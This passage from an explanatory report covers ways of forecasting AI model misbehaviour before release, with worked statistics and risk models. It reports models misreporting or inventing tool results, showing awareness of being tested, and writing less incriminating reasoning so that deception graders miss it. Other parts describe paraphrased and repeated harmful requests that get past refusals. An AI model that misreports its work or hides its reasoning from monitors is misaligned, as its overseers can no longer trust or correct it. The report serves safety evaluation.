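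For two of the releases, the researchers tested the method retrospectively, on results they could already have seen. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. By then users had already had the conversations being forecast, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. Hindsight could not influence the later forecasts, so they are a fair test of the method's accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have known on release day.

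### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. Only 13 cases were in comparable categories and had a real rate that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model scored 0.0%, so the prompts could not show a change in either direction. In real use, the rate of such content rose about eighteenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, though only to 2 per 100,000 replies.

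The simulation also had to compete with a very simple forecast, which was that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It failed to beat that forecast overall. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule penalised forecasts that made the observed counts improbable. A few categories show how the two methods differed:

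| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model in use | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which a team that assumed no change would have missed. But it forecast a large fall in made-up facts, and they increased. The simulation was less accurate overall than the no-change forecast only because of this category. The researchers had mistakenly registered the previous model's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. With the wrong number, the simulation appeared to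 be ahead, although not by a statistically significant margin.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. It beat the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging, because a release team most needs warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so the team cannot choose to trust the simulation only in those cases. A sensible team would compare both forecasts and investigate when they conflict.

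Comparing two simulations is also more reliable than reading a rate from one. To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the researchers compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so a fault that affected both equally cancelled out. The same fault would distort a forecast of the rate itself. Most of these forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure, which is accurate enough to distinguish a misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies from one that occurs 100 times in 100,000, but not to show that a system is just inside a limit.

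The simulation's worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

To find out where such errors came from, they ran GPT-5.4 a second time, now on conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. This gave an estimate in which the requests were up to date but the simulated surroundings were unchanged. The total error then splits into two parts:

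*forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ estimate with new requests) × (estimate with new requests ÷ real rate)*

The first bracket measures only the effect of using old requests, because the model and the simulation are the same in the numerator and the denominator. The second measures only the mismatch between the simulated surroundings and the real product. The two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate even when both are substantial.

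Mismatched surroundings caused most of the largest errors. Had the surroundings matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This implies that the mismatch alone accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, and they have since corrected it. If they are right, later forecasts should improve, but no new trial has shown this yet.

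The study also tested whether the method could discover misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not tracking it. The researchers ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and it found the behaviour. This is only one success, and it involved a fairly common misbehaviour that the researchers already knew about.

The method did much better than traditional tests on evaluation awareness. All three of the study's measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real conversations, whereas traditional tests were often off by a factor of hundreds.

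### Where the method stops working

If a new model can book travel or control a computer, its users will ask for things that don't appear in conversations with an older model. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Use also changes over time without such a jump in ability. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more between weeks of the same model's use than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled from long periods and now think that the most recent conversations would have worked better.

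Agents are harder to test because a coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. They checked the simulation on work by OpenAI's staff. A model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

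OpenAI used the same approach to test Astra on 54,218 tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This time, however, Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original records because several different models produced them. It prefers the paired test, in which the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may recognise simulations that Sol does not. More reassuringly, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in tasks where neither model showed awareness. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about internal use, because its staff give the model different work than the public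 does.

Failures that are too rare to appear in the sample, or that the grader cannot detect, need other methods. The grader identifies deception largely from the model's written reasoning, for example by finding that the model stated as fact something its reasoning marks as untrue. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI notes that the evidence for evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. If later models hide more without being told to, the predicted rate of deception could fall while the actual rate stays the same. The check after release would not reveal the error, because it uses the same grader.

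Outsiders face a more basic obstacle, which is that only the developer has the conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. They had three models each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The estimated rates of misbehaviour differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, estimates from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deception and similar conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

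This result is surprisingly good for conversations that were up to three years old, but it may make the method look better than it is. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's own earlier models, so it might work less well for another developer's product. Nobody has shown that a similar collection would work for agents.

The invented company, like an outsider, has no records of real use. Before the preview opens, it could have its assistant answer WildChat conversations, which would at least replace its testers' guesses about what people ask. Once it has its first 1,000 users, it could replay their conversations, if they consent, whenever it changes the model. Those users would still be a small and perhaps unusually enthusiastic group, so the forecast for 100,000 people would need its own entry in the register.

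## How many people and how many attempts: from test rates to totals

The invented company can estimate how often its assistant misbehaves by replaying real conversations. To turn that rate into a number of incidents, it also needs an estimate of how much the assistant will be used. It then has to allow for failures too rare to have appeared in any test, and for people who keep trying until one attempt works.

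### Counting exposure

The basic estimate multiplies the number of users by the conversations each one holds and, for an agent, by the actions it takes in each conversation. The company expects a million conversations a week in its limited preview. If it lets the assistant operate a web browser and a typical conversation involves 50 clicks and page loads, the preview produces 50 million actions a week. The failure rate has to use the same unit as the total, so a rate per reply should be multiplied by the number of replies, not the number of conversations.

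A cap on users limits only the first of these numbers. A developer can estimate the others from records of an earlier product, or by measuring use at one stage and applying it to the next. Without a cap, the developer also needs to forecast growth in the number of users. Suppose the company lifted the cap on its preview and the number of users grew by 10% a week. Over 12 weeks, users would hold about 21.4 million conversations, nearly 80% more than the 12 million they would hold if traffic stayed at the first week's level.

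Averages also don't show how unevenly people use a system. Suppose that at general availability one user in 100,000 runs a program that starts 10,000 conversations a week, each an attempt to get something the model should refuse. With 100 million users, that is 1,000 people and ten million conversations, or 1% of the week's one billion conversations. Those 1,000 people would barely change the average of ten conversations per user, but they could account for most of the serious attempts at misuse.

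### Small shares of a very large number

The estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) show what a small rate can mean at the scale of a popular product. OpenAI looked for signs of distress among the people who used ChatGPT in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
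| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 150,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 70,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 150,000 |

The last column is simple multiplication. Its rows cannot be added together, because some people showed more than one sign.

These numbers estimate how many people may be in difficulty, not how many received a bad answer. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies met OpenAI's standard. OpenAI had again picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to all 150,000 users to get 13,500 failures. The estimate of exposure is still useful, because a team that expects 150,000 such users a week can see that even a 1% failure rate would affect 1,500 of them.

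The shares are uncertain. OpenAI called them initial estimates that might change materially, and explained that it had to accept some false alarms to find most of the relevant conversations. When a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the flags. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It will flag 0.15% of all users, nearly half of them by mistake.

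Here too, the rate depends on whether one counts messages or users. Possible psychosis or mania appears in one message in 10,000, but in about one user in 1,400. For suicide, the two columns count different things, since the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. Users are the better unit for a danger that builds up in one person over a week. OpenAI later noted that signs of risk can be spread across messages that look ordinary on their own, so a count of alarming messages would miss some of the people at risk.

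### What a count of zero allows

OpenAI had a vast number of real conversations to search, but the invented company has only 10,000 test conversations, none of which failed. Its measured failure rate is therefore zero, and multiplying that rate by a billion conversations gives an estimate of zero failures, which is no basis for a release.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making the clean result very surprising. Call the rate *p* and the number of test conversations *N*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

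*(1 − p)^N = 0.05*

*N × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3*

*p ≈ 3 / N*

The logarithms are natural, and the last step uses the approximation log(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. Medical researchers use such limits for complications that no patient has yet suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that observing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

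For the invented company, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there could be up to three harmful outputs a week at the first stage, 300 in the limited preview and 300,000 at general availability, before the outside filters are applied. To lower the limit to three a week at any stage, the company would need as many clean test conversations as that stage has in a week, or a billion at general availability.

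The true rate may be far below the limit, but even a much lower rate can matter. If the model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will find no failures about 90% of the time, yet the model will produce 10,000 harmful outputs a week once it is generally available.

Several common practices make the real limit higher than 3/*N*. Testers may write 100 scripts and run each one 100 times. The 10,000 runs give good evidence about those scripts, but they cover only 100 examples of what users might ask, so up to about 3% of possible scripts could still cause trouble. The grader may also overlook failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Or the team may discard every round of testing that contains a failure and start again without changing the model, so that it eventually gets a clean round whatever the failure rate.

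Testers often want to check results as they come in and stop once they have seen enough, but the simple rule does not permit this when failures turn up along the way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The method focuses on new kinds of failure because a developer can usually fix or prepare for a kind it has already seen. The limit remains valid however often the team checks it and whenever it decides to stop.

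Ecologists have long faced this problem when estimating how likely the next animal they see is to belong to an unrecorded species. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If a test of 10,000 conversations found 12 kinds of failure, five of them once each, the estimate would be 5 in 10,000. At general availability, 500,000 conversations a week would then contain a kind of failure that the test had missed, even if the company had fixed all 12.

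Li and colleagues tested their method on records of real coding agents, and it gave lower limits than two methods based on the Good-Turing estimate, even though one of those doesn't allow for repeated checking. The basic method assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of real use, but the researchers extended it to other samples and to graders that make mistakes. It can't help the invented company much yet, because the company has seen no failures. Any failure would therefore be a new kind, and no valid method with the same confidence could put the limit below 3 in 10,000.

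### One person, many attempts

So far each conversation has counted once, regardless of who started it, but someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a person who tries ten times has a 0.1% chance of at least one success. A program that tries 10,000 times, which takes less than three hours at one attempt per second, has a 63% chance.

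In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating a request. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks added to get past the models' training, to five small open-weight models that developers had trained to refuse. They collected each model's single most likely reply to each request, then 10,000 random replies.

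| Model | Requests with a harmful first reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each request is sent once, but not when it is sent 10,000 times. An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and with so many replies, even rare errors could distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful reply when none did. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, because a false alarm rate above about one in 50,000 on that model's replies would have pushed its share of such requests above the reported 17.9%. The judge might still have made more mistakes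 on other models' replies.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate rare probabilities. They made an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse, and collected replies from the copy. They then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. Suppose the copy produces 50 harmful replies in 500, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 50/500 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, the original would probably produce no harmful replies in 500 attempts. The method matched estimates from sampling the original directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

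This more efficient method let the researchers study what happens when a user changes the wording of a request. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Someone repeating the original question would need more than 200,000 attempts to have a 19% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A safeguard that blocks repeated messages would therefore miss the more effective approach, and a test with one wording per request can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

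The method requires access to the model's weights, which most people outside the developer don't have. Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, and they tested them without the filters and account limits of a commercial product. Their percentages are therefore not estimates for ChatGPT or its competitors.

Some dangerous tasks take many steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving from one machine to the next. Evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared position because it would almost never reach that point unaided. If the agent fails every time, the results cover only single steps, and evaluators still need to know what someone could achieve with many attempts.

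*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's chance of finishing a multi-step task depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent has a 1% chance of success each time it attempts one. If a failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of getting them within 50 attempts, counted across all steps, is about one in two million. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is about one in 630.

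Whether a failure erases the agent's progress also affects what failed attempts can show about risk. Suppose evaluators try each of the four steps ten times, every attempt fails, and they want to be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that these results support that claim for up to 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but only for up to ten if the agent keeps its progress. In a real break-in, an intruder who has stolen a password still has it after the next step fails, so an evaluator who assumes a full reset could badly underestimate the risk.

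Both figures rest on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was from the prepared position, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, and it is not enough for it to be true on average. If 1% of attackers have found a trick that works at every step and the rest never succeed, each step taken alone has a 1% success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives one chance in 10,000 for a two-step task, but the real figure is one in 100 because the same attackers pass both steps.

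### Forecasting the worst queries

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test conversation failed. But a team can also measure how close each request came to producing a harmful reply, and some came much closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these measurements to predict failures that had not yet appeared.

They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it will show a given behaviour. A jailbreak attempt that seems to fail may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. From these probabilities one can calculate two kinds of risk for a release that will receive *n* queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them, and is a measure of the most effective attack. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour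 when users send each query once:

*aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour, can be considerable even when each query is very unlikely to produce it. If 100,000 queries each have a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the aggregate risk is about 10%.

To forecast the worst query in a large release from a small test, Jones and colleagues proceed as follows:

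1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p*, and spreads out the small probabilities so that their pattern is easier to see.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share of all queries that would score at least as high, and take the logarithm of that share.
4. Draw the straight line that best fits these ten points.
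5. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, which corresponds to the worst query among *n*.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three known patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of cases above a high score falls by the same factor each time the score rises by one point, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern for language models, but it has to be tested for each model and behaviour.

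Let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* reaches. The line gives:

*log(1/n) = aQ + b*

*−log n = aQ + b*

*Q = −(log n + b) / a*

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues print log *n* − *b* in the last line of their formula, which seems to be a sign error because it does not follow from the line before. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has a plus sign there.

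Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful reply once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Two points are enough to fix a line, with *a* about −5.68 and *b* about −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.51, so *Q* is −1.41. Converting the score back gives a probability of about 1.7%. (With the wrong sign, the answer would be 99.6%.) There is also a quicker way to see the pattern, because each tenfold increase in queries divides −log *p* by the same number, here 1.5:

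| Number of queries | −log *p* for the worst query | How often the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |

A test that took one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing. But on this forecast, someone who finds the worst of the 100,000 queries and sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting a harmful reply. If users send each of the 100,000 queries only once, the same line gives an aggregate risk of about 12%.

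### How far to trust the line

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual risk. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

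A release team is better off with forecasts that are too high than too low, but the size of the errors is a concern. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. With 900 test queries and 90,000 others, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

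Most of these trials measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous fact, as a substitute for the probability that it would give any useful answer. The first takes a single calculation, while the second takes many sampled replies. The researchers tried the more realistic measure on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 queries. Where no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues offer their faster estimates as a way to make such trials feasible. After measuring the risk of 30% of their paraphrased requests, they could predict quite well how likely the worst of the remaining requests was to exceed a given level of risk.

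The method's key assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the main trials, because one model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instructions. Real users' queries vary more, and attackers change their approach when they see what works.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real messages from the toxic part of the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

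They trace such errors to two assumptions that can fail. The tail may not be straight, in which case the line becomes less accurate the further it is extended. Or the test may lack a rare kind of query that is more dangerous than the rest. If one query in 100 million gets past a model's refusals, a test with a million queries will probably contain none, while a release that receives ten billion will get about 100. The ten highest test scores then describe only ordinary queries, and drawing the line more carefully will not reveal the dangerous ones. The second problem could explain why forecasts tended to be too high for one model's uniform queries but were too low for real ones, though the two studies also measured different behaviours.

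Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned small models so that their most dangerous responses fell closer to the predicted line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The researchers warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a poorer measure of real risk, because the model may learn to leak the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. They checked longer replies from two versions of a larger model and found no such leaks after training. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model as large as those that companies release to millions of people.

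Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for releases up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The invented company tested 10,000 conversations. A week of the limited preview brings 100 times as many, which is within that range, but a week at general availability brings 100,000 times as many, which is far outside it. After a week of the preview, the company will have a million real conversations, a thousandth of the weekly traffic it expects at general availability. It could then fit a new line to the riskiest of them, repeatedly sampling responses only to the queries that look dangerous, since the safe ones don't affect the line. The new forecast would still miss any kind of request that first appears among the other 99.9 million users.

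## Who is harmed and how badly

Most wrong answers hurt nobody but a few cause serious harm, so a forecast of harmful outputs is not enough to predict harm. The formula for expected harm reduces these differences to a single average, severity, which the invented company has not yet estimated. To estimate it, the company has to work out what people do with an output and what happens to them afterwards.

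### From an output to an injury

An output causes harm only if someone acts on it, the result is worse than it would have been without the output, and nothing else, such as a pharmacist or a bank's fraud check, prevents the damage.

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 users the wrong dose of a medicine, and 200 of them follow the advice. Twenty of those had misread the packet and would have taken the same dose anyway, which leaves 180. A pharmacist or a relative stops 120 of these in time. The other 60 suffer harm that costs $2,000 each on average, or $120,000 altogether. Averaged over all 1,000 wrong answers, the severity is $120 per answer.

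The company can't learn these numbers by reading the assistant's answers. If the true share of users who follow the advice and the true share whom nobody stops are both twice the company's estimates, the severity is $480.

For deliberate misuse, the company has to assess *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other available systems and tools. Suppose a fraudster succeeds in 5% of attempts with the assistant and 4% without it. If he makes 1,000 attempts either way, the assistant accounts for ten of his 50 successes. But if it also saves him enough time to make 2,000 attempts, his successes rise from 40 to 100, and it accounts for 60 of them. A test that measured only his success rate would miss most of that increase.

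### A risk model for ransomware

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend this reasoning to whole populations of attackers. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and calculate damage by multiplying four factors:

*yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success*

They estimate each factor first for attackers with no useful AI and then for attackers whose AI has a given level of ability.

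Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, criminals break into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The estimates without AI show how much judgement each factor requires:

- **Actors.** The researchers start from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from larger gangs. They estimate that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 80 of the groups attack firms of this size, that 32 both steal and encrypt data, and that about ten break in through flaws in public-facing software.
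- **Attempts.** A group's working capacity suggests 150 attempts a year, past successes suggest 350, and the income needed to keep a group together suggests 400. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to capacity.
- **Success.** An attack has to get through nine steps whose chances of success range from 50% to 90%. Multiplied together, they give 6.4%.
- **Damage.** Recovery costs a firm about $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add $165,000 per successful attack. The total is about $0.8 million.

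Ten groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success, complete 128 attacks a year and cause about $102 million of damage.

Small changes in these inputs have large effects. If each of the nine steps were a tenth more likely to succeed, the chance of completing an attack would rise from 6.4% to about 15%. To estimate how many groups both steal and encrypt data, the researchers used 40% as the share of ransomware attacks that involve stolen data, but their sources range from 30% to 96%. Using 90% would raise the estimate from ten groups to about 21 and double the estimated damage.

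Multiplication also means that one very difficult step can keep the overall risk low. Developers rely on this when they test for a skill that attackers lack, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. If the model doesn't supply that skill, they can argue that the risk would stay low even if everyone had the model. The argument fails if attackers can get around that step.

### How experts fill the gaps

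No records show how the success of real attacks changes with an AI system's test scores, so Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants. For the ransomware scenario, Murray's team invited 43 security specialists, and nine took part. The team told them which security exercises an AI system could solve and asked how each factor would change. The specialists gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again.

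Each specialist had to supply 50 sets of estimates for this scenario alone. For all nine scenarios, the researchers therefore also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different experts. They drew 100,000 random combinations of values from these simulated experts' ranges. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Ransomware against smaller firms | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 |
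|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) |
| Damage per year | $102m | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) |

The two columns are not comparable in the last two rows, which seem to show that AI makes attacks less likely to succeed and adds almost no damage. The researchers calculated the left-hand figures by multiplying the most likely value of each factor, and took the right-hand figures from the most common result among the random combinations. Multiplying the most likely values with AI would give a success rate of about 11%. Average damage was higher with AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

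The upper end of the range for yearly damage is about 200 times the lower end, and even that range may understate the uncertainty. The human specialists predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Using simulated experts may also have made AI look harmless in scenarios where it isn't. In two scenarios, expected damage was lower with AI than without it, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed some of the highest values.

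The factors can also rise together. If a new method of attack spreads, more groups will try it, and each will try more often. Suppose that in half of all years there are five groups making 100 attempts each, and in the other half there are 15 groups making 300 each. Multiplying the average number of groups (ten) by the average number of attempts per group (200) gives 2,000 attempts a year, but the true average is 2,500. Murray and colleagues allow for part of this by taking all the values in each combination from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one factor stays pessimistic about the others.

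Some of the scenario's figures were checked against real data. If all affiliates earned as much per person as those in the scenario, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, which is reasonably close to one estimate of actual payments in 2024, $813 million. But ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the scenario, and the comparison does not test the estimates of what AI adds.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The calculation leaves out how defenders might respond and assumes that attackers can get past every safeguard. It also compares AI with no AI, whereas a company releasing a model in 2026 needs to compare that model with the ones criminals already have. It can't cover a completely new kind of attack, because no one has figures for one. For now, it is mainly useful for showing people who disagree about the total which factor they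 disagree about. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones, because if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none follows, everyone can see that it needs correcting.

### A laboratory trial with novices

An experiment can replace an expert's guess about one of the factors. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence.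 The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. The language models clearly did not make most beginners competent virologists, but with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Before the trial, the researchers had expected success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

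Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but an analysis chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

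For the core sequence of three tasks in a row, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be wrong to estimate that effect by cubing 1.42. If 66 of 1,000 similar beginners would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with language models, with an interval from 46 to 155. A cautious release team would plan for 155, but even that figure depends on the 66 being exact, and the 66 comes from five people.

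To apply the result to a newer model, a team has to assume that the main obstacle was the physical work, not the quality of the answers. Some evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the language models more did no better at growing cells, the only task where the researchers checked this. But in another task the language models often recommended the wrong materials, which a better model might not do. Two of the most recent models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the second half of the trial. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to what beginners could get out of mid-2025 models at the time.

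Applying the results for beginners to skilled users assumes that skilled users would gain about as much. They might gain more, because they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next, or less, because they already know most of what the model could tell them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect, but they looked only at the cell-growing task and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice.

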